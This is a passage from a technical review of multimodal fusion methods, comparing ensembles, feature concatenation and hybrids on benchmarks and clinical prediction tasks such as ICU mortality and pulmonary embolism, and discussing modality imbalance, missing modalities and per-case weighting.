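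Burenko and Vetrov also found that earlier papers had reported inflated results on this dataset. Those papers let clips of the same actor appear in both the training and the test data, so a network could learn an actor's face or voice instead of learning to recognise emotions. When Burenko and Vetrov put each actor in either the training or the test data, but not both, the accuracy of the six balancing methods fell by 6.7 to 16.9 points, and the best one fell from 80.9% to 65.0%.

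To control how strong each modality was, they made two artificial modalities from CIFAR-100 photos, again pairing different photos of the same class. A 5/95 split gives one network 5% of the training photos and the other 95%.

| Split | Weaker network | Stronger network | Concatenation | Two stronger networks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/95 | 22.9% | 76.3% | 34.0% | 78.5% | 74.1% |
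| 10/90 | 36.8% | 75.8% | 51.5% | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| 20/80 | 51.8% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| 50/50 | 68.1% | 68.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 86.9% |

The mixed pair was less accurate than the stronger network alone at 5/95 but more accurate at 10/90, where the weaker network got only 36.8% right. The weaker network can help because it tends to be wrong about different photos, and because a network that is right usually has a larger logit for its answer than one that is wrong.

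These artificial modalities favor the mixed pair because they are nearly independent given the class. Burenko and Vetrov ran a harder test in which both modalities came from the same photo, one with only its coarse shapes and the other with only its fine detail. The mixed pair scored 76.6%, compared with 76.2% for concatenation and 77.4% for two fine-detail networks. An X-ray and a note about the same patient are probably more like this case than like two unrelated photos. Burenko and Vetrov also trained most of their networks from random weights. On a dataset of sarcastic posts, where they started from pretrained text and image networks, a mixed pair only matched the best concatenation methods, and mixed ensembles did better with six or more networks.

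### How many networks should each modality get?

Burenko and Vetrov propose giving each modality a share of the ensemble's networks proportional to 1/l, where l is the log loss of a single network of that modality on validation data. If the video network's log loss is 0.8 and the audio network's is 3.2, the shares are 80% and 20%. An ensemble of two would have 1.6 video networks and 0.4 audio networks, which rounds to two and none. An ensemble of four would have 3.2 and 0.8, which rounds to three and one.

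The experiments followed this pattern. On the 5/95 split, two copies of the stronger network beat a mixed pair, but mixed ensembles won with four or more networks. Each extra copy of a network adds less than the one before, so a weak modality eventually adds more than another copy of the strong one. In 18 tests on CREMA-D, the rule chose the best division of networks 11 times and was off by one network in the other seven.

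The rule failed on CMU-MOSEI, where the task is to judge the sentiment of video clips from text, audio and images. When sentiment was classified as positive or negative, the rule chose one network per modality, which scored 77.2%. Concatenation scored 80.0%, and three text networks scored 80.7%. With seven levels of sentiment, the rule's choice scored 47.2%, concatenation 46.0% and three text networks 47.9%. Burenko and Vetrov suggest that the rule is unreliable when the networks are not diverse enough, and say its theoretical basis is unclear.

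Like Bates and Granger's weights, the rule uses only each model's own error and ignores the correlation between errors. It can also give too many places to weak networks on yes-or-no questions. If the two classes are equally common, a network that learned nothing and always outputs 50% has a log loss of 0.69, while a network that is right 80% of the time, with matching confidence, has a log loss of 0.50. The rule would give the first network 42% of the places. With 100 classes, a network that learned nothing would have a log loss of 4.6 and would get 10% of the places alongside a network with a log loss of 0.50. Most medical questions are yes-or-no, so developers there should check the rule's choice against an ensemble of the strongest modality alone.

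### Why joint training can fall below one modality

The concatenation network at 5/95 scored 34.0%, although a separate network reached 76.3% using only one of the same two inputs. This is an extreme effect of *modality imbalance*, a large difference between modalities in predictive strength or learning speed.

*What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* drew attention to the problem in 2019, using Kinetics, a collection of 260,000 videos of 400 human actions. A network given only the video frames classified 72.6% of the test videos correctly. Adding sound lowered accuracy to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow (a map of how each part of the picture moves) lowered it to 70.0%. A joint network could match the video-only network by setting the weights on the other features to zero, but training did not find that solution.

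The paper gives two causes. A joint network has more parameters, so it overfits more easily. Its modalities also overfit at different speeds, so no single training schedule suits them all. The joint networks nearly always had higher accuracy than the video network on the training videos and lower accuracy on new ones. Stopping training early, starting from pretrained encoders, and joining the features at an earlier layer helped little or not at all.

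The paper's solution, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier alongside the joint one and trains on a weighted sum of their losses. A classifier gets more weight if its loss on held-out data falls quickly, and less if the gap between its training loss and held-out loss grows. On Kinetics, the weights were 0.63 for video, 0.01 for sound and 0.36 for the joint classifier, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. The problem did not arise on a collection of sound events, where ordinary joint training already beat both single modalities.

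Burenko and Vetrov tested each encoder of the joint 5/95 network on its own, using its half of the final classifier's weights. The encoder for the weaker modality scored 18.4% and the one for the stronger modality 18.9%, while a network trained only on the stronger modality scored 76.3%. The likely reason is that the weaker modality has only a twentieth of the photos, and the training pairs repeat each of them about 19 times. The network can memorise these photos and use them to classify nearly every training pair, which brings the training loss close to zero and leaves little error for the strong encoder to learn from.

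Separate training avoids this because each network has to lower its own loss. It also lets developers join features later. Willis and Bakos (2025), in *Exploring Fusion Strategies for Multimodal Vision-Language Systems*, trained a text network and an image network separately on film reviews, froze both, and trained a new classifier on their outputs. The new classifier was more accurate than either network alone, even though the image network was weak. They call this late fusion, but it is feature concatenation with separately trained encoders.

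Joint training has an advantage when one input is unreliable. Burenko and Vetrov added heavy noise to one half of a balanced CIFAR-100 split, which reduced the accuracy of the network trained on that half to 7.0%. Averaging it equally with a network trained on the clean half gave 57.3%, while joint training by concatenation gave 70.2%. A pair of networks trained on the clean half scored 71.7%. The joint network learned to rely on the clean photos, which an equal average cannot do. Fitted weights would probably recover most of the lost accuracy.

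### Labels that depend on both inputs

Suppose a disease occurs in exactly those patients who have one of two findings but not both, a pattern known as the *XOR* ("exclusive or") problem. One finding is visible on the X-ray and the other is in the note. Each is present in half of all patients, independently of the other.

| X-ray finding | Note finding | Ill? | Image model | Note model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
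| No | No | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If half the patients with a certain X-ray finding are ill, and so are half of those without it, an image model that relies on this finding correctly predicts 50% for everyone. The same can be true of a model that reads the clinical notes. Both models are then perfectly calibrated, but every patient has the same pair of predictions, so neither averaging nor stacking can separate the ill from the healthy. A model that sees both inputs could still be right every time if the X-ray and the notes together determine who is ill.

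Training the two models together would not help if the system still adds their logits. Let f be the image model's logit and g the note model's, each a function of that model's finding, which is 0 or 1. Classifying all four cases correctly requires f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) to be negative, and f(1) + g(0) and f(0) + g(1) to be positive. This is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which cannot be both negative and positive.

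Feature concatenation has the same limit if the classifier is a single linear layer, because its logit is also a sum of one term per modality. The concatenation networks in Burenko and Vetrov's experiments have such a classifier, so the experiments compare two ways of training a sum and provide little evidence about networks that can learn interactions. To learn interactions, a concatenation network needs at least one more layer after the features are joined.

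Real tasks can come close to XOR. *Jointly Modeling Inter- & Intra-Modality Dependencies for Multi-modal Learning* (Madaan, Makino and colleagues, 2024) reports results on NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photos. The dataset's creators paired each sentence with some photos that make it true and others that make it false. A model given only the photos was right 52.1% of the time, and one given only the sentence was right 53.0% of the time. Multiplying their predictions gave 54.3% accuracy, while a model given the sentence and photos together reached 85.3%.

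Hateful Memes is a less pure example. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is harmless on its own but mean above a picture of a skunk. Where possible, they paired each hateful meme with a harmless version that had a different picture or caption, such as the same words above roses. In the balanced test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of words and picture, and 10% are hateful through the words or picture alone.

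| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of the two | 63.2% |
| Feature concatenation | 61.5% |
| Best network that mixes words and image regions throughout | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

The difference between the average and the text model is smaller than the variation between training runs. Burenko and Vetrov describe this benchmark as an exception to their findings. In their tests, a text network scored 71.3%, an image network 51.4%, and a concatenation network 72.4%, which beat their ensembles. The concatenation network cannot represent interactions between text and image, so its gain over the text network must come from something else. They suggest that the image encoder may act as a regulariser, letting the text encoder train for longer before it overfits.

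Newer models that read image and text together are nearly as accurate as people. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several fine-tuned vision-language models with accuracies of 80% to 81%. One small model scored 63.1% before fine-tuning and 72.2% after training on the labels alone. It reached 80.2% when Xu and colleagues first trained it on background knowledge about the memes, such as historical events and cultural symbols, and then gave it extra training on the cases it was least sure of. Averaging an image model with a text model would be a poor choice for this task.

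### Can a hybrid cover both cases?

Developers often don't know in advance whether a label depends on interactions between modalities. Madaan and colleagues propose I2M2, which trains one model per modality and one joint model, then multiplies their predictions. The joint model can capture the interactions, and the unimodal models can supply what the joint model failed to learn.

| Task | Unimodal models multiplied | Joint model | All three |
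|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and photos (NLVR2) | 54.3 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| Digits, written and spoken | 68.6 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Questions about photos | 57.6 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| The same, with misleading cues removed | 40.2 | 46.0 | 48.7 |

On knee MRI scans, the joint model did worse than the multiplied unimodal models, and the hybrid did about as well as them or better. The hybrid was never far below the better of the two approaches in these tests, so the claim held. Its gains over the better approach were small, except on the questions with misleading cues removed.

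Burenko and Vetrov found conditions in which the claim fails. They compared the hybrid with ensembles of four unimodal networks, which have the same number of parameters as the hybrid. The ensembles were more accurate by 1 point on the balanced CIFAR-100 split (88.9% against 87.9%), by 7 points on the 5/95 split (82.0% against 74.9%), and by about 5 points on CREMA-D. On the 5/95 split, the hybrid was also less accurate than the stronger network alone, which scored 76.3%. Weak members can lower the accuracy of a hybrid that gives its three members equal weight, just as they can with any other average.

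This comparison doesn't test the hybrid's main advantage, because the joint member was a concatenation network, which can only add up evidence from each photo. With a network that takes both photos as a single input instead, the hybrid beat three unimodal networks on the balanced split, 88.0% to 85.9%. With twice as many networks on each side, the unimodal networks led again, but only by 0.4 points. The training may also differ. Burenko and Vetrov describe the hybrid as an average of log-probabilities, while Madaan and colleagues train all three members separately and then fine-tune them together, which could reduce the influence of a weak member.

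Multiplying three predictions can also distort the probability. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the modalities are independent given the diagnosis, and the joint model correctly gives a patient an 80% risk, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the two unimodal predictions gives the same odds from the same evidence. The product of all three counts that evidence twice and gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy would not show the error. Unless the joint fine-tuning corrects it, a developer who wants to use the hybrid's probabilities would have to recalibrate them on patients who have both modalities.

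## Does fusion help on patient data, and what if a modality is missing?

Adding a second modality usually improves predictions about patients, but often by only a few hundredths of AUROC or AUPRC. The gain shrinks when many patients lack one of the inputs, and it can vanish when one modality is much weaker than the other. Some of the main clinical comparisons use "late fusion" to mean concatenating features, so they are weaker evidence about combining separate predictions than they appear.

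### Averaging a CT model and a records model

One early clinical success for late fusion involved pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal fusion with deep neural networks for leveraging CT imaging*, used 1,837 CT scans from Stanford's medical center and each patient's diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests, vital signs and demographics from the previous twelve months. They discarded any diagnosis code entered during the same visit as the scan or in the 24 hours before it, because such a code might already record the embolism. They built seven fusion models and tested them on 190 patients.

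| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CT scan alone | 0.791 |
| Best model of the records alone | 0.911 |
| Early fusion | 0.899 |
| Joint fusion (better of two designs) | 0.893 |
| Stacking with a small neural network | 0.896 |
| Average, with a neural network reading the records | 0.895 |
| Average, with an elastic net reading the records | 0.947 |

The winning model averaged the CT model's probability with that of an elastic net, a regression that shrinks its weights and drops weak inputs. The CT model was much weaker than the best records model, yet the average beat both, so the disagreements between the two models must have helped.

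The choice of records model mattered more than the fusion strategy. Every fusion model that processed the records with neural networks scored below the 0.911 that the best records model achieved alone. Only a late-fusion design used the elastic net, so the experiment is poor evidence that late fusion beats early or joint fusion.

The published confidence interval for the best model's AUROC, 0.946 to 0.948, is far too narrow. With 110 patients who had an embolism and 80 who did not, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.947 is about 0.016, so a realistic interval is roughly 0.92 to 0.98.

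Huang and colleagues also chose the scans so that embolisms were common, and 58% of the test patients had one. In that sample, 92% of the model's positive calls were correct. In a hospital where 10% of scans show an embolism, only about half would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The model's probabilities would need the same base-rate correction as those of any other model trained on an enriched sample.

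### Fourteen fusion methods on the same patients

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, ran a much broader comparison, a benchmark called CareBench. They started with 73,181 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital and removed planned admissions, repeat stays within one hospitalisation and stays shorter than 48 hours, which left 26,947. In 7,149 of these, the patient had a chest X-ray taken between 24 hours before and 48 hours after admission to intensive care.

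The records held hourly readings of vital signs, urine output, heart rhythm and level of consciousness. Yin and colleagues left out treatments such as dialysis, because a treatment can give away the diagnosis. They set three tasks, each using the first 48 hours of data:

- Phenotyping: which of 25 conditions, such as pneumonia or heart failure, appear in the diagnosis codes for the stay.
- Mortality: whether the patient dies in hospital.
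- Length of stay: which of seven bands, from 2–3 days to more than 14, the stay falls into.

They compared 17 models. Two read only the records (a Transformer and an LSTM, both networks for sequences) and one read only the X-ray. Six of the 14 fusion methods assume that both inputs are present, and the other eight can cope without one. On the 7,149 stays with both inputs, the results were:

| Model | Phenotyping (AUPRC) | Mortality (AUPRC) | Length of stay (accuracy) |
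|---|---|---|---|
| Records alone, Transformer | 0.472 | 0.447 | 0.392 |
| Records alone, LSTM | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.397 |
| X-ray alone | 0.400 | 0.225 | 0.346 |
| "Late fusion" | 0.489 | 0.433 | 0.394 |
| Best fusion method for the task | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.406 |

Yin and colleagues ran a permutation test comparing each fusion method with the best single-modality model. Such a test typically swaps the two models' predictions at random many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. Many of the gains in phenotyping were significant, but the gains in predicting mortality and length of stay often were not. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, testing 14 methods on nine metrics at a 5% threshold would produce about six significant results by chance even if no method were better.

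The mortality result is particularly uncertain. The LSTM's AUPRC had a standard deviation of 0.024 across training runs, which is larger than the 0.018 gap between it and the lower score of "late fusion". Picking the best of 14 methods also overstates the benefit of fusion. On mortality, six of the 14 beat the LSTM, six did worse and two tied, roughly as expected if adding the X-ray made little difference. The evidence for a real gain is much better in phenotyping, where ten of the 14 beat the best records model.

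The tuning was uneven too. Yin and colleagues gave every model the same basic training settings, then searched 20 configurations for each of the eight methods that had settings of their own, including the three best at phenotyping. They did no such search for the single-modality models or "late fusion", so tuning may explain part of the top three methods' lead.

### Which diseases gained

There are large differences between conditions that can't be seen in the averages. This table gives the AUPRC for stays with both inputs, and the records column shows the better of the two records models.

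| Condition | Records | X-ray | "Late fusion" | Best fusion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Conduction disorders | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Pneumonia | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.601 | 0.215 | 0.574 | 0.608 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to which data source contains evidence of each condition. In heart failure, an X-ray can show an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, while the records track the patient's physiology over time. Sepsis appears mainly in vital signs and laboratory values, and the X-ray offers only indirect clues. The X-ray model probably does well on conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical signals, because pacemakers are easy to see on an X-ray.

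The relative strength of the two models predicts the gain from fusion well. In nine of the 25 conditions, the X-ray model trailed the better records model by more than 0.10. In those nine, "late fusion" never beat the records model by more than 0.005, and in six it did worse. The largest loss was 0.027, for diabetes with complications. The seven largest gains were all in conditions where the X-ray model was ahead of the records model or less than 0.06 behind. This matches the condition for averages in the previous section.

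### What "late fusion" meant in this benchmark

According to the appendix of Yin and colleagues' paper, the "late fusion" model feeds features from a Transformer for the records and an image network for the X-ray into one classifier, and all three parts train together. This is feature concatenation, which Huang and colleagues call joint fusion. Yet Yin and colleagues attribute the model's shortfall to late fusion handling each modality independently and then combining predictions. No model in their benchmark averages or stacks the predictions of separately trained models.

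The mortality result therefore looks like another case of modality imbalance. Averaging separate models might have done better or worse, but a stacker could at least have given the weak X-ray model very little weight.

Yin and colleagues also conclude that methods which let the modalities interact capture clinical dependencies that concatenation misses, with pneumonia as their example. The argument is sound, but the evidence is weak. On pneumonia, the best method beat concatenation by only 0.007. InfoReg and AUG, two of the top performers on phenotyping, mainly change how the network trains. InfoReg slows down the stronger modality early in training, and AUG gives the weaker one extra help. MMTM and DAFT, which do exchange information between the encoders, scored 0.472 and 0.480 on phenotyping, below concatenation's 0.489.

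Fusion didn't make the predictions fairer either. In phenotyping, every fusion method had a larger gap in AUPRC between racial groups than the Transformer using only records. Several of the best methods, including InfoReg, also had a larger gap in ECE. These ECE gaps are the benchmark's only results on calibration.

### Three-quarters of the patients have no X-ray

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 26,947 stays, about 75% of which have no X-ray. For methods that need both inputs, they replaced the missing X-ray features with zeros.

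| | Phenotyping, both inputs | Phenotyping, all stays | Mortality, both inputs | Mortality, all stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best records-only model | 0.472 | 0.479 | 0.451 | 0.504 |
| Concatenation | 0.489 | 0.485 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
| Best fusion method | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.481 | 0.511 |
| Gain of the best method | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

Most of the shrinkage is because only about 27% of the stays include an X-ray, and the rest can't benefit from one. Taking 27% of 0.023 and 0.030 gives 0.006 and 0.008, close to the gains in the table. The calculation is rough, because AUPRC isn't an average over patients and the larger group also gives the models nearly four times as much training data.

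The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that models need special designs to use incomplete data. In phenotyping, four of the eight methods designed for missing inputs beat the records-only Transformer, but so did four of the six that received zeros in place of missing inputs. One of those six, InfoReg, had the highest AUPRC for mortality and tied for the highest in phenotyping.

*MedFuse* (2022), an early method for patients with and without an X-ray, passes the features of whichever modalities are present through a network that accepts sequences of any length. On all stays, it tied for the best AUROC in predicting mortality, scoring 0.874 compared with 0.867 using the records alone. But in phenotyping, its AUPRC was 0.010 lower than with the records alone.

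Yin and colleagues also removed X-rays, raising the share missing from 0% to 80%. InfoReg and AUG lost accuracy more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care, two methods built for missing inputs. Training that doesn't neglect the rarer modality may therefore matter as much as a design that tolerates its absence.

### Handling an absent modality

When each modality has its own model, the simplest way to handle a missing modality is to report the other model's probability. Under the product rule, this is exactly right if the absence itself carries no information, because a missing X-ray then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

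Substituting a neutral-looking value for a missing modality can distort the prediction. Suppose a system averages logits and enters 0 for a missing X-ray. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, so a patient whom the note model puts at 4.7% ends up at 18%. Entering the logit of the 10% base rate is better, but a patient whom the note model puts at 40% still falls to 21%. The same substitution is harmless under the product rule because the base rate cancels, leaving the patient at 40%.

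The effect of replacing features with zeros is less predictable, because it depends on what the network has learned. If many training patients also had zeros, the network can learn that they stand for a missing image, but a network trained only on patients with complete data treats them as an X-ray unlike any it has seen. Zeros may have done reasonably well in CareBench because most patients in the training group had no X-ray.

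Dropping the missing modality's branch can still give a miscalibrated probability, because doctors don't order tests at random. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, give the example of breast screening, where only women with an abnormal mammogram have a biopsy. They use three standard categories of missing data. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, as when a machine fails. They are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on information in the dataset, and *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on something the dataset lacks, such as how ill the patient looked.

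In the earlier example of 1,000 coughing patients, 150 have a high fever and 60 of them have pneumonia, so the note model gives each of the 150 a 40% risk. Suppose doctors X-ray the 100 who look sickest, of whom 54 have pneumonia, and send the other 50 home, of whom 6 have it. The 40% is correct for the 150 patients together, but 54% of those with an X-ray and 12% of those without have pneumonia. Reporting 40% for a patient without an X-ray would overstate the risk more than threefold.

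The remedy is a fallback fitted on the patients who lack the X-ray, which can be as simple as a new intercept for the note model's logits. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) includes a calibrated fallback in its mortality model. Two modalities need one combined model and two fallbacks, but five modalities have 31 combinations, most with too few patients to fit a fallback. The diagnoses used to fit the fallback may also be unreliable, since a patient who never had an X-ray is less likely to have received a firm diagnosis of pneumonia.

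Imputation replaces a missing modality with an estimate. M3Care, one of the methods in CareBench, estimates the missing features from clinically similar patients, and SMIL reconstructs them from the modalities that are present. An X-ray estimated from a patient's note can't contain more information about that patient than the note does. The estimate can help a network that requires both inputs, but the product rule would count the note's evidence twice, as it does when the note only describes the patch.

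The last option is to train the combination on patients with and without each input. A stacker can do this if it has an extra input that is 1 when the X-ray is missing and 0 otherwise. It then learns that patients without an X-ray tend to be healthier. This improves the probabilities as long as doctors order X-rays in the same way. If the hospital starts to X-ray everyone with a cough, or the scanner breaks down for a week, patients without an X-ray will have a different level of risk than they did in training.

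In *Actionwave*, a benchmark of bedside signals such as heart tracings and blood pressure waves, Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cope when more signals are missing. One ensemble already handled the natural gaps in surgical data, but its AUROC fell from 0.619 to 0.583 when they removed half the sensors. Elaborate ways of handling missing signals helped little. On the surgical data, one of nine roughly matched the models' ordinary treatment of gaps, and the other eight lowered the average AUROC.

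### Why the comparisons disagree

An Oxford intensive care study, published in December 2026, was much more favourable to late fusion. It compared early, intermediate and late fusion for six cardiovascular conditions, using various combinations of images, tables, text and time series. Multimodal models often beat single-modality ones, by up to five points of AUROC, and late fusion performed best and was the most robust. The benefit was especially clear for patients whose single-modality predictions were uncertain.

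The Oxford result conflicts less with CareBench than it seems to. Heart failure, coronary disease and conduction disorders were among the seven conditions that gained most from fusion in CareBench, and for these the X-ray model was close to the records model or ahead of it. The Oxford study's six heart conditions are therefore a more promising test for fusion than CareBench's list, which includes diabetes and kidney failure. The Oxford study could also use text, which CareBench didn't.

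Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion is not one-size-fits-all*, used CT scans and records to predict death after a pulmonary embolism and major cardiac events (heart attack, stroke, heart failure or death from heart disease). Their "late fusion" joins the features of two frozen pretrained encoders and trains a new risk model on them. *Contrastive alignment* adds a preliminary step that trains the features so that one patient's scan and records resemble each other more than they resemble other patients'. The table gives AUCs with a hand-picked set of record variables, for the original institution and for an outside group of patients.

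| Model | Embolism deaths | Embolism deaths, outside group | Cardiac events | Cardiac events, outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT alone | 0.837 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.725 |
| Records alone | 0.748 | 0.620 | 0.732 | 0.691 |
| Joined features | 0.819 | 0.717 | 0.790 | 0.733 |
| Joined after contrastive alignment | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.794 | 0.722 |

Joining the features helped where the two modalities were about equally strong and hurt where the records were much weaker, the same pattern as in CareBench. In the outside groups, joining the features gained less than 0.01 on either outcome. For embolism deaths, CT alone beat records alone by at least 0.06 in both groups, whichever way Zhang and colleagues represented the records, although they write in their discussion that records were the more informative modality.

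How the records were represented changed the results as much as the fusion method did. Using a pretrained network's summary of each patient's coded history raised the AUC of joined features for embolism deaths from 0.819 to 0.846. For cardiac events, the same summary performed at about chance by itself, with an AUC of 0.502, and adding it lowered the AUC of joined features from 0.790 to 0.757.

The outside groups also had different base rates. One-year mortality after embolism was 7% at the original institution and 19% outside it. If nothing else differed, a patient given a 20% risk by a model calibrated at the original institution would have a risk of about 44% in the outside groups. Zhang and colleagues say that calibration needs testing before any clinical use.

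The papers disagree partly because they use "late fusion" to mean different things. Huang and colleagues averaged probabilities. By Huang and colleagues' definitions, the "late fusion" in CareBench is joint fusion, and the "late fusion" in Zhang and colleagues' paper is early fusion. Counting papers for or against "late fusion" would therefore mix three operations.

The benefit of fusion also depends on the prediction task. Martin (2026), in *Explainable multimodal deep learning models for variable-length sequences in critically ill patients*, combined physiological signals with clinical concepts such as "weaning" and "extubation". Fusion raised the AUPRC by less than 0.01 for events in the near future and by more for events at least 24 hours ahead. Vital signs probably already provide most of the warning of an imminent crisis, while a doctor's plans and impressions are more informative about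 the coming days.

In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, the best way to combine signals and records depended on the hospital setting. A form of feature interaction did best in intensive care, joined features or weighted predictions worked well in surgery, and late fusion did best in the emergency department. On the surgical data, weighted predictions and a gated network had almost the same AUPRC (0.1255 and 0.1256), but weighted predictions had a lower ECE (0.025 versus 0.031).

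### Study designs that inflate the gain

Some studies test a model on text that already contains the answer. In *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Chest X-Ray Alert Classification*, Winarno, Nur and colleagues combined a model of X-rays with a model of the radiologists' reports to flag abnormal cases, but their labels came partly from the same reports. The text model had an AUROC of 0.894 and a weighted average of the two models' probabilities had 0.903, but their own analysis found the difference inconclusive.

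Winarno and colleagues acknowledge this leak, which Shahid and Iqbal avoided by leaving the reports out. The leak can make fusion look much better than the image alone, because the reports contain the answer, but barely better than the text alone, because the image can then add little.

Text written after the outcome causes a similar problem. Falcone, Forestiero and Settino (2026), in *ICU Mortality Prediction via Multimodal Learning on MIMIC-IV Clinical Data*, added text from discharge summaries to admission data and reached an AUROC of 0.940 for short-term mortality. Doctors write a discharge summary at the end of a stay, when they know whether the patient survived. The paper's conclusion describes the text as admission notes. The parts of a summary that restate the patient's condition on arrival would be a fair input, but the description of the hospital course would not. Such a study is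 convincing only if it uses text that existed at the moment of prediction.

Fusion can do better than one modality alone and still do worse than another. In Peng and colleagues' intensive-care data, the best fusion method had an average AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.606 for bedside signals alone and 0.632 for records alone. A paper that compared fusion only with the signal model could truthfully report an improvement, even though a hospital would do better using only the records. On the surgical data, fusion scored 0.712, higher than both the records (0.690) and the signals (0.634).

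The baseline also needs as much care as the new method. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) challenged the assumption that specialised multimodal designs improve performance. They reimplemented 19 prominent methods under the same conditions and compared them with a simple late-fusion Transformer on nine datasets with up to 23 modalities. Another useful control is an ensemble of models trained on the strongest modality, as Burenko and Vetrov used. CareBench has no such control, so some of its gains may come from adding a second network rather than a second kind of data.

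The least visible problem is the choice of patients. A study that needs every modality for every patient usually excludes anyone with a gap, and the remaining patients may differ in ways that make a modality look more informative than it is. A simulation by Choi and colleagues demonstrates this with the XOR pattern from the previous section, in which patients are ill if they have exactly one of two findings. In clinical terms, suppose the X-ray is missing for 80% of patients with the finding in the note and for 20% of those without it. Among patients who have an X-ray, 80% then lack the note finding, so they are ill only if they have the X-ray finding. An image model tested on this group reaches an AUROC of 0.80, but it would score about 0.5 if tested on everyone.

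To correct for this, Choi and colleagues weight each patient by the inverse of their estimated chance of having complete data. In the example, X-rayed patients with the note finding count five times each and those without it count 1.25 times, which restores the original balance. With these weights, the image model's AUROC falls to 0.49. The correction has to apply to both training and testing.

They then applied the method to 98,397 patients who had both an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a heart ultrasound, to learn whether a chest X-ray would help the ECG detect structural heart disease. Only 12.8% of the patients had an X-ray. Among these, about 5% of the information that the ECG and X-ray carried about the disease was unique to the X-ray. After the correction, this share was 1.8%.

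The method assumes that the data are missing at random, which no test can confirm. If doctors ordered X-rays because of something they saw but didn't record, the weights would be wrong. A hospital considering X-rays for everyone with an ECG needs the corrected figure. If it only wants to make better use of the X-rays its doctors already order, it can test fusion on those patients without the correction, as long as ordering habits stay the same.

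## Should each case get its own weights?

Per-case weights help if a model becomes less confident when its input is bad. But networks often stay confident on bad input, and the weights then favour the wrong model. In tests with artificial noise, per-case weights have beaten fixed weights by up to ten percentage points of accuracy, though a later study that reran one of the methods found no gain on one of the same datasets.

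### When one input is bad

A fixed weight reflects how good a model is on average. If the image model and the note model are equally good, developers might give each a weight of one half. But if a patient moves during the X-ray and blurs the image, or a clerk files another patient's note in the record, the prediction from the bad input still counts for half of the result, even though it is unreliable for that patient.

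How much a blurred X-ray harms the combined prediction depends on the combining rule. A model calibrated on both blurred and sharp X-rays would output a probability close to the base rate for a very blurred one. That prediction has almost no effect under the product rule, just as substituting the base rate for a missing X-ray has none. With an equal average, however, a base rate of 10% would pull a note model's 40% down to 25%. Per-case weights can therefore correct two separate problems. Averaging lets uninformative predictions dilute informative ones, and models can make confident predictions for inputs unlike any in their training data.

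### The theory of confidence weighting

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, analyse a weighted sum in which each weight depends on the case:

f(x) = w₁(x)·f₁(x₁) + w₂(x)·f₂(x₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two models' outputs. The main theorem limits the average loss of f on new cases, and its core takes two steps. The logistic loss is convex, so if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the loss of the weighted sum is at most the weighted sum of the models' losses, w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives:

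average loss of f ≤ Σ [average(wₘ) × average(ℓₘ) + Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ)]

Zhang and colleagues then replace each model's average loss with its training loss plus a term for the network's complexity and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. A fixed weight has zero covariance with its model's loss. If per-case weights have the same averages as the fixed ones and each falls as its model's loss rises, the covariances are negative and the bound is lower.

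Suppose each of two models has a loss of 0.2 on good input and 1.0 on bad input. For every patient, exactly one of the two inputs is bad, and each is bad equally often. Equal weights give a bound of 0.6 on the fused model's loss. Giving a weight of 0.8 to the model with good input and 0.2 to the other lowers the bound to 0.36. Swapping these weights raises it to 0.84.

The theorem compares two upper limits on the loss, so it doesn't prove that the loss itself is lower. With fixed weights, the limit is a weighted average of the models' losses, which can never be below the better model's loss. But a fixed average of the models often beats the better model because the models disagree, and the theory doesn't account for that benefit.

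### When confidence misleads

The simplest per-case weight is each model's confidence in its predicted class. For example, suppose a patient has pneumonia, the note model gives pneumonia a probability of 80%, and the X-ray is blurred. The table shows the fused probability for two possible outputs of the image model on that X-ray. The last column uses a steeper weight, the prediction's distance from 50%.

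| Image model's output | Equal weights | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (unsure) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 (confident and wrong) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

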